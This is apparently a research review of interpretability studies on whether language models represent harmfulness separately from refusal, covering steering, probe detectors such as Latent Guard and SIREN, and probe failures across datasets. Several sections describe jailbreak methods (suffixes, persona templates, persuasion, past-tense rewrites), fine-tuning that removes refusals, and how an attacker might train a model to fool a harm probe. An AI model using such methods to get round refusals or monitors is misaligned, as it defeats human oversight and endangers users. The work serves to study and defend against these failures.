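Evidence from smaller models raises a serious concern that the harmfulness direction could reflect which token ends the instruction. In *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) gave the same safety training to 1-billion-parameter models from 75 separate pretraining runs. In 71 of those runs, the instruction's final token explained where prompts fell along the harmfulness direction. A direction like that could separate two datasets just because one has more prompts ending in a question mark. The same may not be true of Zhao and colleagues' models, which have 7 or 8 billion parameters, and Chang and colleagues wrote the rule for sorting the runs after seeing the data. Researchers could easily check for this effect by giving every prompt the same final token,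 or by comparing only prompts that already share one.

The grouping result also describes only averages. An average score can be above zero even when a large minority of prompts score below zero. Zhao and colleagues' detector applies the same kind of score to one prompt at a time. Among harmful Sorry-Bench requests that the model had accepted, it labelled 93.9% as harmful on Llama 2, but only 59.3% on Llama 3 and 54.6% on Qwen2. On each of the two newer models, more than 40% of these requests therefore fell on the harmless side of the boundary and are possible recognition failures. The claim that models recognise the harm and comply anyway fits Llama 2 fairly well on these prompts, but fits Llama 3 and Qwen2 perhaps half the time.

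The claim about the last prompt token has better independent support. Chang and colleagues took pairs of models that were pretrained separately on the same data and were vulnerable to different jailbreak prompts. For each prompt, they set one model's position along its refusal direction at the last token to the other model's value. Over 12 such transplants, this closed about half (0.49) of the gap between how often separate runs usually agree on refusals and how often two copies of one run agree. Agreement got much worse when they assigned the values to the wrong prompts. A single number per prompt, set at the last token, therefore strongly influences whether these small models refuse.

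### Two directions from mostly the same prompts

Zhao and colleagues next compared the harmfulness direction, taken at the last instruction token, with the refusal direction, taken at the last prompt token. The average cosine similarity between them was only about 0.1.

This number isn't enough to show that the model has two separate concepts. Both directions came mainly from the same prompts. The main difference is the token at which the researchers read the hidden states, and states at different tokens differ for many reasons.

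Reblitz-Richardson measured one of those reasons. He used the *participation ratio*, which estimates how many directions a set of hidden states effectively varies in. If $\lambda_i$ is the variance along the $i$-th principal axis, the ratio is:

$$\mathrm{PR} = \frac{\left(\sum_i \lambda_i\right)^2}{\sum_i \lambda_i^2}$$

The ratio equals 10 when the variance is spread evenly over ten axes and is zero on all the others. At the token where the model commits to a reply, he found ratios between 8.6 and 14.7 on four newer models (OLMo-3-7B, Qwen2.5-7B, Llama 3.1 8B and GPT-OSS-20B). At tokens within the text itself, the ratios he gives for the first three were all above 33. The refusal direction thus comes from a small set of axes that the harmfulness direction does not share, and the two would probably have low similarity whatever each represented. He calls the separation "architecturally favored".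 On GPT-OSS-20B, the harm direction at the instruction token had a cosine of 0.16 with the refusal direction. The low similarity also appears on a newer model, then, but it is weak evidence that the model represents harmfulness and refusal as separate concepts.

The average also hides a pattern across layers. In *HARC*, Chua, Wu and colleagues (2026) extracted both directions again from Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, using 300 harmful prompts from AdvBench and 300 harmless ones from UltraChat, a set of ordinary conversations. On Llama 3.1, the two directions were closely aligned around layer 12 and nearly at right angles in the late layers. They report the same general structure in five model families. So the directions can also be separated in newer models, but this depends on the layer.

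This qualification affects how to interpret the steering experiments, in which Zhao and colleagues added each direction to the hidden states of harmless requests, one layer at a time. On Llama 3, the harmfulness direction worked best at layer 9, where the model refused 94% of the requests, and the refusal direction worked best at layer 11, where the model refused 100%. These layers are close to the depth at which Chua and colleagues found the two directions most similar in the next version of the model. If Llama 3 has the same structure, adding either direction at these layers may have partly amounted to the same intervention.

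On Llama 2 and Qwen2, the harmfulness direction caused far fewer refusals than the refusal direction did. Zhao and colleagues speculate that these models use the harmfulness signal in deciding whether to refuse, but that it is sometimes not enough by itself. The result fits a two-step account, but it would also fit a direction that captures something only loosely related to harm, such as subject matter. The researchers therefore needed a test in which raising the perceived harm and pushing towards refusal would have different effects.

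### The reply inversion test

Steering along either the harmfulness or the refusal direction ordinarily makes a model reply "Sorry" to a harmless request, because the model either mistakes the request for a harmful one or is pushed directly towards refusing. Zhao and colleagues separated the two cases by asking the model whether the prompt could cause harm, so that a model that recognised harm would answer "Certainly" instead of refusing.

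They start with a harmless instruction, such as a question about how to kill the lights in a room, to which the unsteered model should answer "No". They then add one of the two directions at a chosen layer and record how often the answer is still "No". For harmful instructions, they subtract the directions instead. On Qwen2, the main results were:

| Instruction | Correct answer | With the harmfulness direction | With the refusal direction |
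|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless | "No" | Adding it moves answers to "Certainly" | Adding it mostly leaves "No" in place |
| Harmful | "Certainly" | Subtracting it moves answers to "No" | Subtracting it does not produce "No" |

If the harmfulness direction changes the model's estimate of how harmful the request is, adding it should produce "Certainly" here, even though the same vector produces refusals in an ordinary conversation. The results matched this prediction. A vector that only made the model more agreeable would also produce "Certainly", but it would make ordinary refusals rarer. Together, the two results make the test persuasive, especially on Llama 3, where the harmfulness direction caused refusals most reliably. Zhao and colleagues report the same pattern on Llama 3 and Qwen2.

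The refusal direction seems to influence the choice of words more than the judgment behind them. Adding it kept the answer at "No", and subtracting it from harmless instructions tended to produce "Certainly", although the instructions were no more harmful than before. The study calls the share of "No" answers a refusal rate, which can mislead, because "No" is a proper answer to the question and a refusing model would not answer it. The experiment shows that the refusal direction favours negative wording in this setting, but not whether it also encodes a decision to decline.

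The researchers also applied the two vectors to different tokens. They added the harmfulness direction only to the tokens before the question about harm, so that it would change only how the model interprets the instruction. The refusal direction had almost no effect when applied to those tokens, so they applied it to every token of the input, including the closing tokens. The results compared in the table therefore differ in both the vector and where it was applied. The failed version of the experiment partly makes up for this, since it suggests that the refusal direction does not change how the model interprets the instruction even when applied to the same tokens. A complete comparison would also require applying the harmfulness direction to the whole input.

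The direction might represent violent or illegal subject matter rather than harmfulness, since a vector for that subject matter could also lead the model to say that a request could cause harm. Rebuilding the direction with hard negatives and rerunning the test would help separate the two. Until then, the result supports only the claim that at least one direction at the last instruction token can change a model's answer to a question about harm in a way that the refusal direction does not.

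### Which jailbreaks leave the harm score high

Zhao and colleagues used the two scores to study how three types of jailbreak work. *Adversarial suffixes* are strings of near-gibberish that a computer search has optimised to make the model comply. *Prompt templates* place the request inside a prepared script, often one that assigns the model a rude or reckless persona. *Persuasion* rewrites the request to include an argument for answering it, for example, presenting a plan to break into a government database as an educational exercise.

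Suffixes and templates generally pushed the refusal score below zero, while the harmfulness score stayed high on some of the prompts. That pattern is characteristic of a decision failure. Persuasion sometimes made the harmfulness score negative as well, which looks more like a recognition failure.

Either reading could be wrong for some prompts. The study's example template puts the persona script first and ends with the harmful request, word for word. The last instruction token is therefore the same as in the plain request, and if final tokens affect the score, that alone would help keep it high. In the persuasion example, the rewritten request about the database also asks for possible preventative measures, so it may be milder than the original, and a lower score could be correct.

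Chua and colleagues found a broadly similar division on Llama 3.1 8B with newer attacks. They measured how far successful jailbreak prompts lay along the harm and refusal directions at layer 27. DAN, which gives the model a persona, suppressed the refusal signal but not the harm signal, much as the templates had. PAIR, which rewords the request, suppressed the harm signal, as persuasion sometimes had. CodeAttack, which hides the request in computer code, suppressed both.

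The PAIR result fits poorly with the two-step account, however. Those prompts activated the refusal direction at the last prompt token, yet they were successful jailbreaks. If the hidden state there determined whether the model refuses, they should have failed. Perhaps the signal was too weak, or perhaps a reading at one late layer misses what causes the reply.

Chua and colleagues derived a second harm direction by averaging hidden states over the first 32 tokens of harmful and benign replies. DAN and PAIR replies lay near ordinary harmful replies along this direction, even though the PAIR prompts had looked harmless. The researchers conclude that the model recognises harmful content as it produces it. But by then the harmful text is part of the model's input, so a probe could be detecting its vocabulary. They also measured each attack at the token where its signal was strongest, which makes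 a signal easier to find. The finding still bears on diagnosis, because a request that counts as a recognition failure at the end of the prompt may no longer count as one after the first sentence of the reply.

### Latent Guard as a detector

Zhao and colleagues used the harmfulness score to build a detector called Latent Guard. It needs no second model because it reads hidden states that are available before the reply begins. They added some harder examples to the pool for the harmful centroid, including Sorry-Bench requests that the model had refused, because this improved accuracy.

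They compared it with Llama Guard 3, running both on prompts that each model had got wrong. Llama Guard's results differ from model to model because each model failed on different prompts. The figures are the percentage that each detector labelled correctly:

| Model | Detector | Suffix | Persuasion | Template | Harmless, refused | Harmful, accepted |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 100.0 | 0.0 | 76.0 | 84.4 | 45.5 |
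| Llama 2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 41.6 | 100.0 | 100.0 | 93.9 |
| Llama 3 8B | Llama Guard 3 | 99.2 | 6.8 | 50.0 | 50.0 | 37.3 |
| Llama 3 8B | Latent Guard | 91.0 | 65.0 | 100.0 | 78.5 | 59.3 |
| Qwen2 7B | Llama Guard 3 | 97.8 | 17.8 | 91.4 | 50.0 | 59.4 |
| Qwen2 7B | Latent Guard | 100.0 | 75.0 | 53.5 | 91.6 | 54.6 |

Latent Guard did better than Llama Guard in 11 of the 15 comparisons, tied in one and lost in three, which is impressive for a detector built from two averages of 100 prompts each. Its low detection rates are better evidence about recognition than its wins. On Llama 2, it labelled only 41.6% of successful persuasion prompts harmful, and its lead looks large because Llama Guard detected none of them. On Qwen2, it detected 53.5% of template jailbreaks, compared with 100% on each of the other two models, so the claim that templates leave the harm signal intact does not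 hold equally well across models.

The table also has little variety in its harmless prompts, which all come from XSTest, a dataset that contributed to the harmless centroid. Most columns contain only harmful requests, so they cannot be used to measure false alarms.

Results on unfamiliar data were much worse. ToxicChat consists of messages that real users sent to a chatbot, and it has both safe and unsafe examples:

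| Detector | Safe messages labelled correctly | Unsafe messages labelled correctly | Average of the two |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama Guard 3 | 92.6% | 47.2% | 69.9% |
| Latent Guard, Qwen2 | 80.1% | 34.0% | 57.1% |
| Latent Guard, Llama 3 | 83.5% | 31.7% | 57.6% |
| Latent Guard, Llama 2 | 35.3% | 72.7% | 54.0% |

None of the three versions of Latent Guard did much better here than the 50% average that guessing would give. The Llama 2 version called almost two thirds of the safe messages harmful, while the other two missed about two thirds of the unsafe ones. A badly placed threshold would produce errors like these, since the scores for new data can fall almost anywhere relative to zero. We can't tell from the accuracies whether a better threshold would fix the detector or whether unsafe messages don't tend to score higher than safe ones at all.

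The centroids are also easy to move. On a moderation dataset from OpenAI, the Qwen2 version at first detected between 20% and 51% of the harmful texts, depending on the category. Zhao and colleagues then added a small number of examples from the category they were testing (50 for sexual content, for example), and accuracy rose to between 83% and 95%. They consider this an easy fix. But these figures cover only harmful categories, and moving the harmful centroid towards the new data could raise accuracy on them while causing more false alarms on harmless texts from the same source.

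The poor results on unfamiliar data are ambiguous about what the model represents. Qwen2 may not represent the harm in a hateful forum post, or it may represent it in a way that centroids built from plain requests do not capture. Accuracy jumped after a few examples were added, which favours the second explanation if false alarms did not also rise.

### Fine-tuning the model to comply

Anyone who can download a model can train it to stop refusing, so Zhao and colleagues tested whether this training also changes the harmfulness score. They steered a model against its own refusal direction to get examples of it complying with harmful requests, then fine-tuned it on between 50 and 400 of these examples. Afterwards the model accepted harmful requests it had not seen in training, but its average harmfulness score on them had barely changed.

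This is the clearest case of decision failure in the study, because the researchers caused the change in behaviour and could compare the same model before and after. The result is also roughly what one would expect from the training, which rewarded only the words of the reply. A model can learn to begin replies differently without changing how it represents the request, and training on a few hundred examples does little to change anything else.

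The result at the last prompt token is harder to explain. Zhao and colleagues computed the vector from harmless requests that the fine-tuned model accepted to harmful requests that it also accepted. If hidden states there group by whether the model refuses, this vector should have had little to do with refusal, since the model accepted both groups. Yet adding it to other harmless requests made the model refuse at high rates, and the effect weakened only slightly as the number of training examples grew.

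One explanation is that the gap between the two groups had shrunk but kept its direction, and steering made it large enough to affect the model's behavior again. Another is that fine-tuning left the refusal signal in place but stopped the model from acting on it. In that case, the failure would occur after the refusal signal had formed at the last prompt token, and a low refusal score would not reliably indicate compliance. Comparing the length of the gap before and after fine-tuning would help decide between these explanations.

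The harmfulness score may not stay stable under other kinds of training. Reblitz-Richardson found that full-scale supervised fine-tuning rotated the directions for moral content in OLMo-3. Chua and colleagues deliberately changed the relevant directions by fine-tuning models with an objective that rewards activating the harmfulness and refusal directions together on harmful prompts. The two directions became much more closely aligned in the targeted layers. Jailbreak success rates fell by more than a factor of four on both Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 7B, although the training also included direct practice at refusing, which may explain some of the improvement. An attacker who knew about the probe could try the reverse by adding a term to the training objective that lowers the harmfulness score on harmful requests. The 400-example experiment did not test a detector like Latent Guard against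 that kind of attack.

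## Probes that learn phrasing instead of harm

A harm probe trained on harmful prompts from one dataset and harmless prompts from another can reach high accuracy just by telling the datasets apart. Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025), in *False Sense of Security*, argue that published harm probes mostly do this. They trained support vector machines, not centroid probes, on the last token's hidden state at the last layer. A support vector machine places its boundary as far as it can from the nearest training examples of either class.

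### Accuracy within and across datasets

Wang and colleagues used seven chat models from the Gemma 3, Llama 3.1 and Qwen 2.5 families, with 4 to 72 billion parameters, including larger models than most work in this field covers. For each probe, they took up to 500 prompts each from one harmful and one harmless dataset and held out 20% for testing. Accuracy exceeded 98% for every pair of datasets.

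They then trained probes on harmless prompts from Alpaca and harmful ones from either BeaverTailsEval or ForbiddenQuestions, and tested them on three datasets not used in training. HarmBench and AdvBench contain only harmful requests, and Dolly only harmless ones. On Llama 3.1 70B, the probe trained with BeaverTailsEval fell from 99.6% accuracy to 13.0% on HarmBench but still reached 85.6% on Dolly, because it labelled most prompts in both datasets harmless rather than guessing at random.

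The results are easier to compare as the percentage of prompts that each probe labelled harmful, which should be 0 for Dolly and 100 for the other two:

| Model | Harmful training data | Dolly (harmless) | HarmBench | AdvBench |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.0 | 29.0 | 41.7 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.8 | 7.5 | 15.2 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | BeaverTailsEval | 14.4 | 13.0 | 16.7 |
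| Llama 3.1 70B | ForbiddenQuestions | 5.4 | 0.5 | 0.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | BeaverTailsEval | 20.8 | 16.5 | 21.7 |
| Gemma 3 27B | ForbiddenQuestions | 10.2 | 0.0 | 1.2 |

One plausible reason for the very low numbers is that ForbiddenQuestions consists of questions, while HarmBench and AdvBench, like Alpaca, consist largely of commands. A probe that had learned to separate questions from commands would label nearly all of HarmBench harmless. Wang and colleagues did not test this explanation, but their other experiments examine phrasing more generally.

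### Word counts, cleaned prompts and rephrasing

As a text-only baseline, Wang and colleagues trained naive Bayes classifiers, which count how often each word or short sequence of words occurs in the two classes. The classifiers' accuracy within a dataset pair ranged from 0.84 to 1.00 and mostly exceeded 0.95. An accuracy of 98% on such a test is therefore little evidence that a probe has found anything beyond vocabulary, though the result doesn't show that the probes rely on the same words. They report the comparison only within dataset pairs, so we don't know whether the classifiers would do better or worse than the probes on HarmBench.

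Their most informative experiment used GPT-4o to replace the dangerous content in each harmful request with something innocent while preserving grammar and length, so that "How to make a bomb" became "How to make a bread". The correct label for these *cleaned* prompts is harmless, but the probes on Llama 3.1 8B, with Alpaca as the harmless training data, labeled almost four in five of them harmful. Accuracy was 20.6% on cleaned AdvBench prompts and 21.0% on cleaned HarmBench prompts.

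GPT-4o then rephrased the cleaned prompts, changing their sentence patterns but keeping their harmless meaning. Accuracy on Llama rose to 96.0% for AdvBench and 98.0% for HarmBench. The probes labeled prompts differently even though the meaning was the same, which is strong evidence that they responded to phrasing.

However, Wang and colleagues report no scores for the original harmful requests rephrased in the same way. If the probes also labelled those harmless, phrasing would explain nearly all of the results. If they still labelled them harmful, the probes would be responding to content as well. The cleaned prompts are also oddly worded. The instructions to GPT-4o suggested turning "launder money" into "lauder clothes", which a model might process as a misspelling of a word related to laundering. Rephrasing would tend to remove such traces of the original wording along with the sentence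 pattern.

Vocabulary mattered too. On XSTest's harmless requests with alarming words, the probes raised false alarms on 40% to 80% of prompts.

### How a centroid probe makes the same errors

Wang and colleagues got similar results on Gemma 3 4B with logistic regression and a small neural network, which both scored about 23% to 30% on cleaned prompts. They did not try a centroid probe, but its direction also picks up any consistent difference in phrasing between the classes. A short calculation shows when that difference would produce the same errors.

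Suppose that harm adds the same vector $v$ to every hidden state, and that phrasing adds $a$ in the harmful dataset and $b$ in the harmless one. Leaving out what all prompts share, the harmful centroid is $v+a$ and the harmless centroid is $b$. If $u = a-b$ is the difference in phrasing, the harmfulness direction is $d = v+u$. A cleaned prompt keeps $a$ but loses $v$. Relative to the midpoint $m$ between the centroids, it lies at $\tfrac{1}{2}(u-v)$, so its side of the boundary depends on the sign of:

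$$(a-m)\cdot d = \tfrac{1}{2}(u-v)\cdot(u+v) = \tfrac{1}{2}\left(\lVert u\rVert^2-\lVert v\rVert^2\right)$$

The probe labels cleaned prompts harmful whenever phrasing moves hidden states further than harm does. Under the same condition, it labels a new harmful request harmless if the request is phrased like the harmless training prompts. Such a request lies at $v+b$, which gives the same expression with its sign reversed. The imbalance between $u$ and $v$ could therefore explain both the false alarms on cleaned prompts and the missed requests in HarmBench.

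Neither error requires the harm signal to be weak. If $u$ and $v$ are perpendicular, with lengths 2 and 1, every harmful request scores exactly 1 higher than its cleaned version on $h\cdot d$. Accuracy on the cleaned prompts would be zero, but the AUROC for separating the originals from the cleaned versions would be 1. Wang and colleagues could have computed that AUROC from their existing prompts, and it would have been a better test of whether their probes detected any harm.

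The calculation also shows that drawing both classes from the same source reduces the problem by keeping $u$ small. Klerings and colleagues roughly do this with their matched prompts. Zhao and colleagues built their centroids largely from different datasets for each class, so their centroids are more exposed to the problem.

### Whether the probes lost the ranking or only the threshold

Wang and colleagues report accuracy but no AUROC, so a misplaced threshold could explain some of the collapse. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so AUROC can't be computed on it alone, and accuracy is the share of harmful requests the probe detects.

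The Dolly results show that a misplaced threshold is not the whole explanation. The Llama 3.1 70B probe trained with BeaverTailsEval labelled 14.4% of Dolly harmful but only 13.0% of HarmBench. If every HarmBench request had scored above every Dolly prompt, a threshold low enough to flag some of Dolly would have flagged all of HarmBench, so the ranking must have been imperfect. These two percentages limit the AUROC for HarmBench against Dolly to between about 0.11 and 0.87, which rules out an excellent ranking but allows anything from terrible to fairly good. Of the 14 combinations of model and training data, nine produced probes that flagged a larger share of Dolly than of HarmBench.

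Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, measured the ranking directly. He collected 18 datasets with about 105,000 prompts and trained logistic regression probes on all but one dataset at a time, testing each probe on the dataset left out. He compared this with ordinary cross-validation, in which training and test prompts come from the same datasets:

| Model | AUROC, same datasets | AUROC, dataset left out | Difference in points |
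|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.996 | 0.912 | 8.4 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 0.999 | 0.920 | 8.0 |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | 0.998 | 0.845 | 15.4 |
| Qwen 3.5 2B | 0.998 | 0.829 | 16.5 |

Ordinary cross-validation thus inflated AUROC by 8.0 to 16.5 points, but the probes still ranked prompts from unseen datasets far better than chance. This failure is much milder than the one Wang and colleagues found, and Fomin's probes had many more training sources. His figures also cover more than harmful requests, since many of the malicious prompts are attempts to extract a password or injections, which hide instructions in material such as emails. And because he pooled the scores from all the datasets, the AUROC includes easy comparisons, such as an injected email against an everyday question. Comparisons within a dataset are often impossible, since only seven of the 29 held-out datasets in *Latent Undertow* (2026),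 which follows Fomin's procedure, contain both malicious and benign prompts.

Fomin's probe on Llama 3.1 8B detected 42.8% of HarmBench requests. HarmBench has no harmless prompts, so David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, ranked each harmful dataset against one shared pool of harmless prompts. On the same model and layer, the AUROC for HarmBench was about 0.81. The two studies used different collections of datasets, so these figures come from different probes. Together they suggest that much of the low detection rate comes from the threshold, and that the ranking is decent but far below the 0.99 AUROC found in within-dataset tests.

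Accuracy also depends on how different the test dataset is from the training data. When Fomin left out HarmBench and AdvBench together instead of one at a time, average accuracy on the two fell from 71.1% to 44.6%. Training on one had apparently helped the probe classify the other.

### Dataset identity

Fomin trained another classifier to predict which dataset a prompt came from. It was right 89.1% of the time using the last layer's hidden states, and 96.6% using sparse features extracted from an earlier layer. After he merged two similar datasets, six of the resulting 17 contained only malicious prompts and five contained only harmless ones, so recognising the dataset is enough to label any prompt from those 11 correctly.

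Datasets with both classes also inflate accuracy. On five datasets with a reasonable mixture of the two, accuracy fell by a weighted average of 12.5 points when Fomin left the tested dataset out of training. A probe can use regularities within a dataset, such as the attack templates its compilers favoured, even when the dataset's identity alone does not reveal the label.

Fomin tried to remove the dataset information by deleting the 16 directions that best predicted the dataset, then retrained the probe. Average accuracy on left-out datasets fell by 1.75 points, while deleting 16 random directions changed almost nothing. Accuracy on individual datasets changed much more, rising by 21.4 points on one and falling by 34.4 on another. The directions that identify a dataset seem to overlap with those that help detect malicious prompts, so deleting them also removes useful information. Fomin does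 not claim that dataset shortcuts cause the whole gap. When he deleted 14 features he had identified as shortcuts, pooled AUROC changed by only 0.1 points.

His study also includes a close relative of the centroid probe. This probe compares a prompt with the average of each class but uses Mahalanobis distance, which adjusts for how widely the hidden states vary in each direction. Its accuracy on left-out datasets was 76.0%, compared with 81.8% for logistic regression. Most of the shortfall came from injected instructions, so the comparison does not show that centroids are worse for plain harmful requests. It also gives no sign that averaging protects a probe from changes of dataset.

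### What a failed probe implies about the model

If phrasing alone separates the classes in a probe's training data, the probe can tell them apart without learning to detect harm. Its failure on other data then shows the limits of what the probe learned, and the model may represent much more. Wang and colleagues' data support this distinction. They asked three of their models whether prompts from Alpaca, Dolly, AdvBench and HarmBench were malicious, and the models answered correctly for 96.5% to 100% of each dataset. The models could evidently identify harmful requests, at least when asked. Wang and colleagues do not report the same test on the cleaned prompts or XSTest, where it would have been harder.

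They also plotted the hidden states along the directions of greatest variance and found that cleaned prompts lay close to the harmful originals. They infer from this that structure influences the representations more than meaning does. That may be true of the largest sources of variation, but harm could lie along a direction with little variance, which would not show up in such a plot but which a well-trained probe could still use.

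A probe on the last token of the full chat template might also have learned about the coming reply instead of the request, because Zhao and colleagues found grouping by refusal at that token. There is little evidence for this explanation. Wang and colleagues found similar failures in base models, which have had no refusal training. On AdvBench, probes on the base versions of Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen 2.5 14B did slightly better than those on the chat versions (46.7% against 41.7%, and 45.7% against 43.4%). Using a middle layer didn't fix the problem either.

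Fomin's comparison of tokens suggests the opposite. His probe detected 42.8% of HarmBench requests at the marker that ends the user's turn and 65.0% at the last prompt token. The later token may have helped because it carries information about refusal, which would let the probe detect more of these requests without better measuring whether the model recognises harm.

David and Fomin added a short instruction after the user's message that asked the model to classify the input, which changed what the model was doing at the token they probed. The AUROC for HarmBench on Llama rose from about 0.81 to 0.91, so more usable information was available than the original probe had extracted. The names of the classes hardly mattered. Averaged over nine datasets, the labels "malicious" and "benign" raised AUROC on Llama by 3.8 points, and the meaningless labels "A" and "B" raised it by 3.6. David and Fomin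 therefore do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

### Controls for keywords, length and encoding

*Breaking Refusal in the First Half* (Kwon, 2026) offers some evidence against the claim that probes detect alarming words rather than harm. Kwon trained logistic regression probes on AdvBench and Alpaca, using the last prompt token of small open models. On Qwen 2.5 1.5B, the average harm score, on a scale from 0 to 1, was 0.983 for AdvBench requests that contained words from a fixed list of alarming terms and 0.982 for those that did not.

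The listed keywords did not explain this probe's scores. But both groups came from AdvBench, so a probe that had learned AdvBench's phrasing would have given the same result. XSTest is a better check because its harmful and harmless prompts come from one source. On XSTest, the harmless prompts averaged 0.21 and the harmful ones 0.49, with an AUROC of 0.79. Only 12% of the harmless prompts exceeded the usual threshold of 0.5, a far lower false alarm rate than Wang and colleagues found.

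Kwon acknowledges that his probe is tied to AdvBench's style, since harmful requests scored an average of 0.97 on AdvBench but only 0.49 on XSTest. Training on harmful prompts from several sources raised harmful requests' scores but also increased false alarms on harmless XSTest prompts from 12% to 64%, well within Wang and colleagues' range. The probe's ability to ignore scary words therefore depended on the training mixture. Kwon's results show that a probe can detect more than keywords, but he did not produce one that works across sources.

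The length control tests only whether length explains which harmful requests the model refuses. The model refused 41 harmful requests and answered 29, and neither prompt length nor the number of alarming words predicted which it would refuse (AUROC 0.50 to 0.54). The harm score predicted refusal moderately well (AUROC up to 0.72), and adjusting for length and keywords made no real difference. The experiment doesn't show how well length alone would separate AdvBench from Alpaca, which is the contrast the probe learned.

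Luo, Deng and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring the Wrong Thing*, tested length as a predictor of the harm label and found an AUROC of only 0.49 to 0.62. Their harm score uses the model's attention instead of its hidden states, but their controls would work for any internal score. When they encoded only the harmful prompts, using base64 or a simple letter-substitution cipher, the harm score separated the classes with an AUROC of 0.85 to 0.89. A statistic that measures only how varied the characters are, without using a language model, reached 0.997 to 1.000. When they encoded the harmless prompts as well, the harm score fell to between 0.50 and 0.52, because it had been detecting the encoding.

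### A detector trained on mixed datasets

*LLM Safety From Within* (Jiao, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports the most optimistic results. It presents SIREN, a detector built from the internal states of Llama and Qwen models with 0.6 to 8 billion parameters. Like Klerings and colleagues' centroid probe, SIREN averages over all the tokens of a text. At each layer, a linear probe selects the individual numbers that best predict harm. SIREN then gives more weight to layers whose probes did well, and a small neural network combines the results.

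Jiao and colleagues trained SIREN on seven benchmarks that each contain harmful and safe examples, so knowing which benchmark an example came from does not reveal its label. On the test portions of those benchmarks, SIREN's average F1 score, which penalises both missed harm and false alarms, was between 85.6 and 86.7. Specialised safety models built on the same underlying models scored between 70.7 and 83.4. SIREN had the advantage of training on examples from all seven benchmarks, and Fomin's results suggest that such an advantage can be large.

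The claim that SIREN "generalizes to unseen benchmarks" rests on only one benchmark, Think, which contains reasoning that models wrote in response to harmful prompts. SIREN beat the safety models there by an average of 11.2 F1 points at the 8-billion-parameter size. Think is a new dataset and a new type of text for SIREN, but written reasoning about a harmful request can still contain plenty of harmful vocabulary, and the main experiments compare SIREN with other safety models, not with a word-count classifier. The result is therefore stronger evidence that SIREN works as a detector than that the model recognised harm in the original request.

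In SIREN's layer comparisons, single-layer probes on Qwen 3 4B worked best in the middle layers and less well at the last one, which Jiao and colleagues attribute to the last layers' role in predicting the next token. Still, weighting all layers equally lowered SIREN's F1 score by only about 1.3 points on the two models they tested. A centroid probe that averages over every layer may therefore lose less performance than one would expect from the single-layer results.

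### Controls a credible harm probe needs

The training data should include harmful and harmless prompts from each source, matched as closely as possible for grammatical form and topic. This has to be done before computing the centroids, because Fomin's attempts to remove dataset information afterwards helped little. A classifier trained to predict the source from the hidden states can show how much dataset information remains.

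Researchers should hold out whole datasets from training for testing, and hold out related datasets together. For each held-out dataset, they should report AUROC along with the detection and false alarm rates at a threshold fixed in advance. If a dataset contains only harmful prompts, researchers can compute AUROC against a shared pool of harmless ones, but the pool should resemble the harmful prompts in style. Otherwise the AUROC may again measure the difference between two sources.

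Word-count, length and keyword classifiers need to be tested on the same unseen datasets as the probe. If the classifiers and the probe both do well within a dataset but only the probe does well outside it, the hidden states have provided information that the vocabulary did not. Wang and colleagues' comparison within datasets can't show this, whichever method does better.

Harm and phrasing should vary independently across the prompts. Each request therefore needs four versions: the harmful original, a harmless counterpart with the same grammar, and a rephrasing of each. A harm probe should rank both harmful versions above both harmless ones. Any translation or encoding has to apply to both harmful and harmless prompts. People should check the rewritten prompts, because an automatic rewrite can leave traces of the original harm or produce phrases that nobody would type.

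## The same harmful request in different grammatical forms

Klerings and colleagues varied harm and phrasing independently by rewriting matched harmful and harmless requests in eight grammatical forms. Models refused some forms far less often than others, but a centroid probe trained on one form was about equally accurate on all of them. The researchers concluded that the models still recognise the harm and that grammar interferes with refusal. The behavioural result is solid, but the probe supports only part of this conclusion. The rest depends largely on the results of their steering and retraining experiments.

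### The past-tense jailbreak

The idea came from a simple jailbreak. Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2024), in *Does Refusal Training in LLMs Generalize to the Past Tense?*, had GPT-3.5 Turbo rewrite the 100 harmful requests in JailbreakBench as questions about the past. To take a harmless example, a command to write a bread recipe would become a question about how people used to bake bread. They made 20 rewrites of each request and counted an attack as successful if a GPT-4 judge marked at least one reply as unsafe.

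The success rate on GPT-4o rose from 1% for direct requests to 88% for rewritten ones. It rose from 0% to 53% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet and from 0% to 27% on Llama 3 8B. A single rewrite was enough for 57% of the requests on GPT-4o. The figures depend on the judge. When Llama 3 70B judged the same GPT-4o experiment, it put the success rate at 65%.

Questions about the future worked less well, with success rates of 61% on GPT-4o and only 5% on Claude. Andriushchenko and Flammarion offer two possible reasons. The models' safety training may have contained more harmful requests about future or hypothetical events than about past ones, or the models may treat questions about history as more benign. If the second reason is right, the models fail at least partly because they don't fully recognize the harm in past-tense requests.

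Results from OpenAI's o1 models, which write out their reasoning before they answer, suggest the opposite. In successful attacks, summaries of the reasoning included an acknowledgment that the request might be harmful, and the model then often answered anyway because the question was historical. This suggests that the failure was in the decision to answer, but the reasoning comes after the prompt, so it doesn't show what the model represented while reading the request. The replies were also often less specific than a direct answer would have been, and some contained only general information. If a model answers in general terms because a question is historical, it may be sensibly judging that question to be milder.

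These rewrites also turned commands into questions and present tense into past tense at the same time. Klerings and colleagues separated the two changes.

### Eight forms and 16 models

The researchers started with JailbreakBench's matched harmful and harmless requests, all phrased as commands. They told Llama 3.3 70B to rewrite each request in seven other forms without changing its meaning. They then checked samples of each form by hand and rewrote the test requests that Llama repeatedly failed to rephrase.

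The table illustrates the forms with a harmless request. It also gives the number of JailbreakBench requests that Gemma-2 2B, the smallest model in the study, answered in each form when it gave one reply per request:

| Form | Illustration | Harmful requests answered (of 100) | Harmless requests answered (of 100) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Imperative | Explain how to bake sourdough bread. | 0 | 75 |
| Declarative | I would like to know how to bake sourdough bread. | 2 | 70 |
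| Conditional | If someone wanted to bake sourdough bread, how would they do it? | 24 | 92 |
| Nominalised | What does the baking of sourdough bread involve? | 21 | 87 |
| Present question | How do people bake sourdough bread? | 11 | 84 |
| Past question | How did people bake sourdough bread? | 17 | 83 |
| Future question | How will people bake sourdough bread? | 12 | 84 |
| Passive question | How is sourdough bread baked? | 10 | 92 |

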